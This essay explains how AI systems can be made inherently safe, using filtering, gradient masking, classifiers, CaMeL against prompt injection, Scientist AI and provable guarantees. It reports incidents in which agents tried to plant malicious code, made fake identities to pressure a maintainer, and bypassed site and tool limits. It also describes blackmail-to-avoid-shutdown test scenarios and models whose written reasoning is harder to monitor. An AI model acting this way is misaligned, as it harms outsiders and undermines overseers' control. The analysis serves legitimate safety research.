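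A very capable model might also work out the missing knowledge from what remains, since a model that can discover new science could presumably rediscover old science. Models with 6.9 billion parameters are too weak to test this, and the objection becomes stronger as models improve. Filtering would still remove the easiest way to get the knowledge, because a model that has to reconstruct a long procedure has more chances to make a mistake than one that learned it from a textbook.

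O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own computers could keep the sensitive papers in a separate database and let the model consult it only for trusted users, such as approved laboratories. The knowledge is then outside the model, and the company has to control access to it as it would for any other confidential file.

### Putting the knowledge where it can be deleted

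Filters miss some documents, and larger models learn more from each document, so even a few missed documents could matter. Developers could instead let the model learn the dangerous material, confine what it learns to a small set of parameters, and then delete those parameters. Cloud and colleagues proposed this method, called gradient routing, in 2024. A gradient is the list of changes, one for each parameter, that would make the model's prediction slightly better. A developer can influence where the model stores what it learns by controlling which of these changes take effect.

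Shilov and colleagues' version is called selective gradient masking. Before training starts, they set aside some parameters in every layer for the unwanted subject. In one experiment these made up about 3 per cent of each layer's main components. Training then treats documents differently according to their labels:

| Label | Parameters used for the prediction | Parameters that training changes |
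|---|---|---|
| Unwanted subject | All | Only those set aside |
| Harmless | All except those set aside | All except those set aside |
| Uncertain | All | All |

From the harmless documents, the rest of the model learns to work without the parameters that were set aside. After training, the developer sets those parameters to zero.

The 2024 method blocked the learning signal as it travelled back through the network, which also disturbed what the other parameters learned. Selective gradient masking first calculates every parameter change normally, then discards those that would store unwanted knowledge in the wrong place.

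This can work better than filtering when some of the uncertain documents are dangerous. A dangerous document that nobody has recognised can change any parameter, but in Shilov and colleagues' experiments, such documents mostly changed the parameters set aside. Those parameters already handle the subject, so they tend to absorb more of it. A filter has no similar way to correct its mistakes, so whatever the model learns from documents it misses stays in the model.

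Researchers compared data filtering with selective gradient masking by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Filtering lost much of its effect when even a few Spanish stories got past the filter. Selective gradient masking lost its effect more slowly as more got through, but it left the model slightly worse at English than filtering did.

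They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. For any given level of general ability, their method removed more biology than filtering did. It needed about 6 per cent more training to reach the same general ability. They also measured how much biology text it took to retrain each model to the level of one that had never had any protection:

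| Method | Biology text needed to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (a method called RMU) | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Unlearning was by far the easiest to reverse. Masking did as well as the strict filter but kept the three neighbouring subjects that the filter discarded. As models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, less knowledge leaked into the wrong parameters. That trend is encouraging, but the largest model was less than a hundredth the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, which were also small.

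Moving the knowledge after a model has learned it is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries this with a model made up of many smaller networks, called "experts", only a few of which process each token. The method adds new experts, trains them to take over the hazardous knowledge, and then deletes them. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4 per cent on the hazardous-knowledge test after the deletion, because masking keeps new material out of the old experts but does not remove what they already hold. Additional techniques to push out the old knowledge left about 30 to 37 per cent, which a final cleanup removed.

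A developer can switch off the confined knowledge instead of deleting it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Anthropic, June 2026) describes putting knowledge with both good and bad uses into modules that can be switched on or off. A hospital laboratory might then use a version with the virology module on, while the public uses a version with it off. This solves much of the problem of overlap, but the company still has the whole model. If a thief copied it or an employee changed the setting, the hazard would return at once. Switching the module off is therefore an add-on, whereas deleting it is inherent safety with respect to the knowledge in it.

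### Refusals and classifiers

Refusal training is cheaper than all this because it starts from a finished model, and a model trained this way can still help a biologist with legitimate work. But people have repeatedly got around it with prompts and by retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier research and concluded that prompts can reliably bring out abilities that developers had trained models not to show.

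Companies therefore add guardrails. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes one that uses two models separate from the main one. An input classifier checks what the user writes, and an output classifier checks the answer as the main model produces it. The "constitution" is a written description of the content the system allows and forbids. (Anthropic uses the same word for its much longer statement of how Claude should behave.) Another language model generates training examples from this description, so when a new threat appears, the company can change the description and retrain the classifiers.

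Checking questions and answers separately leaves a gap, because an answer may look harmless until someone reads it together with the question. Perez and Sharma (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed the gap with a classifier that reads the whole exchange. Reading everything is expensive, so a lighter classifier screens all the traffic first and passes on only what looks suspicious. Suppose the light check costs 1 unit per exchange, the full check costs 100, and 2 per cent of exchanges need both. The average cost is then

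1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units

instead of 100. They also use "probes", which multiply some of the numbers inside the main model by fixed weights and add up the results. A probe costs very little because the model has already calculated those numbers in order to write its answer.

The complete system needed 40 times less computing than the version that applied the full check to every exchange, though this comparison doesn't show how much computing the system adds to a model with no classifiers. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack got the model to answer all eight of the test's dangerous questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would have. This is strong evidence of protection against a single technique that works on every question. It is weaker evidence of protection against an attacker who needs only one answer, since an attack could fail this test and still succeed on some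 of the questions.

The system refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic, or 500 exchanges in a million. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of mistaken refusals is lower. But because dangerous requests are rare, most of the people a filter stops may be innocent even when the filter is very accurate. If ten exchanges in a million contained dangerous requests and the system caught them all, 490 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes.

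Classifiers need constant upkeep. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes programmes that paid outsiders to look for ways past its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. In October the company announced that it had met its goal of building an automated system at least as good at finding weaknesses as all the outside participants together. Attackers can automate their search too, so the defenders' main advantage is that they can search first and repair what they find.

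### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released two closely related models. Claude Mythos 5 has exceptional hacking ability and is not meant for general use, while Claude Fable 5 is the public version, with more safeguards. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, classifiers check prompts to Fable 5 for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, copying the model's abilities into another model, and building advanced AI. Fable 5 can refuse a flagged request, or a weaker model can answer it.

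*Redeploying Fable 5*, which Anthropic published when it brought the model back after a temporary withdrawal, says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. It says that safeguards keep Fable 5 from offering attackers any such unique advantage. The public product therefore lacks the dangerous ability only while those safeguards work.

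Sending flagged requests to a weaker model is a compromise between adding a safety layer and designing the hazard out. If the classifier flags a harmless request by mistake, the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a poorer one. If the request is malicious, the answer comes from a model less able to do harm. But any malicious request the classifier misses still reaches the stronger model.

The overlap between good and bad uses is a problem for the classifiers too. A newer one that Anthropic introduced with the redeployment flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. An oversensitive classifier is easier to correct than an overstrict data filter, because the company can adjust it within days without retraining the main model.

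Another of Fable 5's safeguards caused trouble because users could not see it. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had secretly limited how useful the model was for AI research. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A hidden safeguard can create a new hazard for honest users, because they may trust a poor result and build on it when an open refusal would have led them to look for help elsewhere.

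### Who can take the protection away?

The answer depends on who has the parameters. Some developers publish them, so anyone can download such an "open-weight" model, run it privately and change it. Others keep the parameters on their own computers and let people use the model only through a website or app.

A classifier gives almost no protection to an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the classifier off. Refusal training changes the parameters themselves, but a moderately skilled user can undo it with further training. The developer also cannot correct a mistake later, because the 2025 International AI Safety Report states that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback" of copies that people have already downloaded. Filtering and deletion are the most valuable protections for open-weight models because the user never receives the dangerous knowledge.

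Even these protect the public only if other developers do the same, because someone who wants dangerous help can choose the least protected model that is good enough. A filtered model differs in this way from the safety bicycle, which protected its rider whatever other people rode.

A hosted model is different because its users cannot retrain it or switch off its classifiers. The company can also watch for misuse and block accounts. This makes the case for safety layers strong, especially for abilities such as programming that the company cannot leave out. The layers' protection would still be lost if somebody stole the parameters, which is a reason to filter the training data of hosted models too.

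### Can good behaviour go deeper than a refusal?

A model with dangerous abilities would still be fairly safe if it were reliably disposed not to misuse them, even in situations its developer had not foreseen. An AI that works on its own needs such a disposition most, since it may cause harm that no user asked for.

Filtering is much less effective for tendencies such as rudeness, which require no particular knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues describe two other groups that removed toxic and similarly harmful text from training data. The resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, even after safety training, possibly because a model needs some familiarity with bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this explanation doesn't extend to precise scientific facts, which a model must know before it can provide them.

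Researchers at Google DeepMind had similar trouble at a later stage of training, when a model learns from examples of good answers, often written by another model called the "teacher". *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in an artificial test. Removing the examples that seemed to cause a trait often did not remove it. For some small sets of examples, the trait disappeared when a different teacher wrote the answers. It apparently spread through something in the original teacher's writing that the researchers could not identify and therefore could not filter out.

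Adding good examples has worked better, but the results depend heavily on which examples are used. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the good choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. It fell to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much of this training text.

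They then got the same improvement with 3 million tokens of examples instead of 85 million. These examples were quite different: a person faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. The model trained on them also did better in a broader test of its behaviour, so it seems to have learned something more general than how to pass one test. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely, and without that step the rate was 19 per cent.

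Training aimed directly at a test can also hide a problem by improving the score without fixing the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. Yet in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas.

Kutasov and colleagues think that the original misbehaviour came mainly from pretraining. When safety training does not cover a situation, the model falls back on patterns from its pretraining text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Part of their evidence is that the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not called Claude. The safety training seems to have become partly tied to the Claude character, and it had less effect when the model played a different one.

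So the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on made-up stories in which AIs behave well, none of them about the tests. With a large and carefully prepared set, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and the improvement lasted through later training. This is the closest that research on dispositions comes to redesign, because it changes how the model behaves by default in situations it wasn't prepared for. But the model still needs other protection, because it resorts to blackmail in almost one test in five.

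The order of training also matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on text about their intended values after pretraining but before training them on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical later training could end up with different values, depending on the text they had been trained on first. That text apparently affects what a model learns from the examples.

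Evidence is mixed on how far good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. In early December 2026, Lindsey (2026), who leads Anthropic's research on the inner workings of its models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more hopeful results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI systems invent training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test not used to develop them, in long conversations, and on models more than four times as large. They did better than methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

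The two findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers already know how to measure, while Lindsey is concerned with behaviour in untested situations, which matters more for inherent safety. An engineer can calculate how hard a new bicycle can brake before its rear wheel lifts, but no one can yet calculate how a model's disposition will hold up in a new situation. Until someone can, a trained disposition may be a real change in the model and still not be enough for a developer to rely on alone.

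### Why developers still need layers

O'Brien and colleagues, whose results make the best case for leaving knowledge out, recommend filtering as one layer among several, an approach engineers call defence in depth. As the calculation for chemical plants showed, an extra layer helps most when it does not fail for the same reasons as the others. Filtering and circuit breaking fail for different reasons. Filtering holds up against retraining, but it cannot stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt. Circuit breaking often can, although retraining undoes it.

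For a hosted model, filtering dangerous material out of the training data also reduces the damage when a classifier misses a malicious request. A model with all the dangerous knowledge can answer that request fully and accurately, but one trained on filtered data will usually give a vague or wrong answer. Keeping a smaller stock of a hazardous chemical similarly limits the damage from a leak at a chemical plant.

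Safety layers inside and around the same model can still fail together, just as fog may cause both a driving model and its checker to fail. Further training can also weaken both a trained disposition and refusal training. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data fails for different reasons, such as the filter missing a document, so it is useful alongside the other layers even when it is far from perfect.

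A safety layer can also weaken without being changed. Many developers monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. The monitors may be as good as before, but there is less written reasoning for them to check. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitors that examine the model's internal calculations directly.

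## Can an AI agent be designed so that it cannot do certain harm?

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a language model prevents only the harm that depends on that knowledge. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks through tools and accounts, can also do harm with ordinary skills. For example, an agent that manages a company's files needs no special knowledge to delete them.

An agent's hazards depend on what it can access and what goals it pursues, as well as on what it knows. Suppose two assistants run on the same model, but one can only draft messages while the other can also pay bills. If both misread a $900 invoice as $9,000, the first writes an incorrect draft and the second overpays by $8,100. Goals matter because an agent that keeps looking for ways to finish a task may find one that its owner would never have allowed.

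### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven of them a hacking exercise in which each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers ran the exercise 122 times with internet access switched on so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a skilled human attacker. They also switched off the developers' anti-hacking classifiers.

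In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions directed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it.

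The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. According to AISI, it was trying to complete a hard task and kept looking for a way to do it. A mistake in the instructions sometimes made the exercise look impossible within its limits, but Mythos 5 also took such actions in some runs where it had everything it needed.

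### Would better instructions have been enough?

AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether clearer information would have helped. They restarted the task from just before the attack, with software imitating the internet so that nothing could reach a real person. A long-running agent works from a summary of what it has done so far. To this summary they added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

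Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. But with about four or more edits, it usually answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly whether the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. A model's answers about right and wrong are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave partway through a long task.

An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, but like other procedural measures, it sometimes failed. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent.

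The researchers then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5 in 1 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Anthropic's newer models tried this far less often, but they also recognised much more often that they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the apparent improvement would remain in real use.

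The models also differed in why they stopped. When Opus 5 did not carry out an attack, it mostly cited harm or the limits of the task in its written reasoning. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, so its score was as good as Opus 5.5's, but it might do worse where the obstacles were smaller. In those runs, attacks that a good disposition should have prevented were prevented at least partly by limited access.

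### Cutting the connection

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder cases. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact but cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

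Running the test without a live connection removed a route to harm but did not change the model. Claude may still try to submit a form that it should leave alone, but there is no real form to submit. This protection works whether or not anyone has understood or corrected the model's behaviour.

Cutting access can be inherent safety or an add-on, depending on how the owner does it. A computer with no network connection has no protective part to remove, and somebody would have to install a connection to bring the hazard back. A setting that blocks traffic on a connected computer is an add-on by the removal test, because one person can change it and the agent will work as before.

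One person can also get the setting wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four earlier incidents in hacking tests that an outside partner had built. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected the whole time, and the people running the tests did not know.

Anthropic has also added a safety layer, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A classifier monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This active measure fails if the classifier misses the attempt, but it is still a sensible addition to a disconnected system because it can catch the sort of mistake that left Claude connected.

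UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) similarly concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests, and testers who want it must justify it.

However, testers who remove the hazard by restricting access may learn less about what the model will do once customers connect it to real accounts. Open access caused the July incident, but it also revealed behaviour that AISI had not anticipated. A simulated internet can replace the real one only if the model behaves the same way on both, and GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

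An owner can also reduce an agent's access without cutting it off. If an agent can pay only with a prepaid card holding $50, it can lose at most $50, regardless of its parameters or who deceives it. Similarly, an agent that can read a calendar but not change it cannot delete appointments. These limits work like the cart's weak motor, which capped the damage without having to detect a wall.

### Why buyers want more access

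A test laboratory can disconnect its agents because it does not need them to do work for anyone, but customers buy agents to get things done. UK AISI notes that people increasingly use models for long tasks without human supervision, and such tasks usually need access to outside systems. An agent that can book a trip and pay for it saves its owner more time than one that can only suggest flights.

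More access makes an agent more capable but also more dangerous, just as a larger wheel made the high-wheeler faster but more dangerous. The danger can grow faster than the number of accounts. If an agent reads from three sources and can act through two channels, there are six ways for something misleading in a source to lead to a harmful action. With ten sources and eight channels, there are 80. Most of these combinations may be harmless, but the owner is unlikely to check them all.

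Each new connection also has an obvious benefit, but its risk is hard to see until something goes wrong. A company that refuses to offer the connection may lose customers to one that does. Those customers have less reason to be careful than high-wheel riders had, because a header hurt the rider, while Mythos 5's attack targeted a stranger who had never chosen to use it.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have released some models to selected partners first, delayed others and paused some training, but that "neither is stopping." These measures delay the spread of capable agents but do not change what an agent can access once it is on sale. If customers will not give up that access, a safer design has to let them keep most of it.

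### CaMeL keeps instructions apart from data

In an attack called prompt injection, a stranger hides instructions in an email, a web page or other text that an AI agent will read. This can work because the agent's language model receives its owner's request and the stranger's text together, and does not reliably tell them apart. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls this an architectural problem that a better system prompt cannot remove. Some risk of confusion remains as long as both kinds of text share the same context.

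Many defences leave the two together. Some filter out suspicious text, some mark which text to trust, and some train the model to give the owner's instructions more weight. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for these defences, filters and special prompts make it harder to pass off an injection as a legitimate instruction, but they act only on how the text looks. Other defences limit what the agent may do after reading the text.

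CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, sets such limits by planning the agent's steps from the owner's request alone. Suppose the owner writes, "Find the price in the plumber's latest email and send it to Maria."

1. A planning model sees this request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the price, looks up Maria's address and sends her the price.
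2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the email and stores the text without showing it to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the price.
4. Before sending anything, the software checks where each piece of data came from and whether a written policy allows it to go to Maria.

Now suppose the email also contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to send the owner's bank statements to a stranger. The planning model never receives that instruction, and the program has no step that fetches bank statements. The second model does receive it, and the instruction may change its output, but this model can only return text, so the worst it can do is give the wrong price.

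CaMeL therefore removes a specific hazard by preventing a stranger's text from adding steps to the agent's plan. The design assumes that the owner's request is trustworthy, that the planning model understands it, and that the software has no faults. It does not guarantee that the information is true, so if the plumber's email gives a false price, or an attacker gets the second model to misread the email, CaMeL will still carry out the intended plan using incorrect data.

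CaMeL is working software that other researchers have tested. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tried it against attacks that corrupt data instead of adding instructions. The separation alone cut the attacks' success rate from 49.1 per cent to 25.0 per cent, and adding the policy checks cut it to 23.1 per cent. The rate stayed that high partly because a flaw in the implementation let some data escape the checks. CaMeL's guarantee about the plan is valuable, but it does not extend to the result.

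The removal test gives different results for CaMeL's two main parts. The policy checks are an add-on, because the program would still send the price without them. The separation is much closer to inherent safety. If someone removes the second model, the agent can no longer read the email and cannot do its job. Restoring the hazard would require redesigning the agent so that the planning model reads the email itself. Nobody is likely to do that by accident, though it takes less work than rebuilding a bicycle frame because ordinary agents that work this way are already available.

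The guarantees of CaMeL and similar systems depend on policy rules that somebody has specified in advance, and *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) questions where those rules come from. A company can write them for an assistant that only handles invoices, but for a personal agent, the right rule may depend on who Maria is and what the price is for. If the rules are too loose, they let harmful messages through. If they are too strict, the owner has to approve many harmless ones, and someone who approves 30 requests a day will probably stop reading them.

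The separation also makes the agent less useful. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* finds that isolating untrusted material is effective but limits an agent's ability to combine information from several sources. The loss is greatest when the owner wants the agent to decide what to do from what it reads. If the request is "Deal with whatever is in my inbox", for example, the planning model cannot write the steps without knowing what the senders are asking for. Requests like this are also why people want a personal agent. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes attempts to reduce this trade-off by letting agents process untrusted data freely and blocking only the actions through which that data could do damage.

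In AISI's July test, Mythos 5's operators gave it a legitimate task, and it chose harmful ways of completing it. CaMeL would not have solved this problem, because no outsider had hijacked the agent.

### A scientist with no goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose removing the pursuit of goals. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict events without trying to bring any about. Its two main parts are a world model, which represents how the world works and generates theories to explain the data, and a component that answers questions by estimating probabilities from those theories. Both parts include estimates of uncertainty. A researcher could ask how likely a drug is to lower blood pressure, given the trials so far, but could not tell the system to get the drug approved.

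One concern is that nobody knows how to give an agent exactly the goals its makers intend. A goal may have a loophole, or the agent may learn a slightly different goal that looks the same in training. Many goals also give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off and to gain power, because both help it achieve them. A system with no goals would lack these reasons.

A predictor can still influence the world. An election forecast, for example, can change how people vote. If training rewarded the system whenever its forecasts came true, it might learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues would therefore choose a training objective that does not depend on what happens after the system answers. They would also ask the system some questions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect, so that its answer cannot affect what it is predicting.

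They expect such a system to become safer as it gets more computing power, because its training problem has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computing brings the system closer to it. This assumes that training does approach that solution and that no hidden goals develop on the way. They propose several precautions against hidden goals. Their paper argues for the approach as a research plan and does not report a finished system.

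One objection is that people can easily turn a good predictor into an agent. A short program could list 20 possible actions, use the predictor to find the one most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out and repeat. The whole system would then pursue a goal, even though the predictor still had none of its own. This is a particularly strong form of the system-safety objection, because the hazard can return without any change to the AI. A Scientist AI is safe in this respect only until somebody connects it to such a program.

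A system that only answers questions cannot book a flight or repair a program overnight, so it would not satisfy customers who want an agent to act for them. It could still cover some of the most valuable uses of AI. Bengio and colleagues argue that scientific research does not need an agent, because probability estimates are enough to generate hypotheses and choose good experiments.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" recognises that companies may build powerful agents anyway, and suggests using a Scientist AI to check them. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. Used this way, the Scientist AI is an added safety layer, since the agent works just as well without it. But a checker with no goals of its own may be more trustworthy than another agent.

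The limit for each action would have to be very low, because small risks add up. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the checker allows any action with less than a one in a million chance of causing a disaster. If every action came close to that limit, the chance of a disaster would be about 1 per cent a day:

10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01

Over a year it would be about 97 per cent. The checker would therefore have to limit the total risk of a long series of actions and make accurate estimates for events too rare to have appeared often in its data.

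### Can anyone prove that an agent is safe?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a stricter standard, under which an AI system must come with a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a mathematical proof or a proven limit on the probability of failure. The guarantee requires a world model that describes the effects of the system's actions, a specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification according to the world model.

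In the earlier cart example, the world model is that the cart moves at the commanded speed, the specification is that it never reaches the wall, and a few lines of algebra show that the formula meets the specification. The same approach can work for a narrow part of an agent, such as a payment tool that must never spend more than $500 a month. A program that adds up the month's payments and rejects any that would exceed the limit is simple enough to verify completely.

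Even here the proof depends on the world model. If the model leaves out a 3 per cent bank fee, payments of $500 will cost the owner $515. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends allowing for more than is likely to happen, where feasible. A designer who assumes a fee of up to 5 per cent would limit payments to about $476, so the total stays within $500 even at that rate. The owner gives up some spending power, just as the cart stopped short of the wall when its designer allowed for sensor errors.

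The specification also leaves out some harms people care about, and a verifier cannot make up for that. For example, paying $400 to a swindler satisfies the rule. For the July test, the right specification would have been something like "do not deceive or harm anyone outside the exercise", and nobody can yet write that as a formula. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about goals, and compare specifying them to writing laws without loopholes.

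A developer can use a proof to identify which designs have a safety property and reject the others. The proof does not itself make a system safe, just as calculating a bicycle's pitch-over threshold does not change the threshold. If the proof covers everything the agent can do, the property belongs to the design. Software that instead checks each action as the agent proposes it is a safety filter, with the advantages and weaknesses of an add-on.

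Progress has been greatest in simple environments. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". It also describes turning part of what a model has learned into ordinary verified code, so that part would no longer depend on the opaque network. This should work only for knowledge that someone can write down. For instance, a physicist can program a method for steering a rocket, but not the way they recognise their mother's face.

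Recent work has not shown how to build an agent that cannot do certain harm. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models in a form that engineers can check mathematically. It cites early results in which researchers could measure a learned model's errors, but presents the complete system as a vision. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions do not show that a world model is safe. An error in the system's observations or memory can still lead to a bad decision, and later updates can make the error permanent.

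So Bloomfield and Rushby's description of such guarantees as speculative still seems fair for a general-purpose agent in late 2026, but it is too pessimistic for a payment limit or a cart, where the world model can be short and the specification exact.

### Does any design play the part of the chain?

The chain let riders go fast while sitting in a safe position. A comparable design for AI agents would keep the usefulness of broad access without the danger.

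CaMeL comes closest to this, for one hazard and a certain range of tasks. An agent built this way can still read the plumber's email and write to Maria, but a stranger's instructions cannot change its plan. Scientist AI is more like the tricycle, which kept riders from being thrown over the handlebars but was slower than they wanted. Safety can be fully proven only for tasks so narrow that ordinary software could often do them.

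Part of the difficulty is that the high-wheeler's large wheel was only a means to speed, but the agent's job is to act through accounts. An agent that can send any email its owner might want can also send a wrong one. A refinery has a similar problem, since it cannot make its gasoline nonflammable.

But many of an agent's hazards come from abilities it doesn't need for its job. An assistant doesn't need to take orders from strangers, and an agent that pays a household's bills doesn't need access to all of the household's savings. A designer can remove hazards like these with little loss of usefulness.

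AISI's exercise also had an avoidable hazard. The testers gave the agents internet access partly so that the agents could download the tools they needed. A local copy of those tools would have worked just as well, without giving the agents any way to reach the maintainer.
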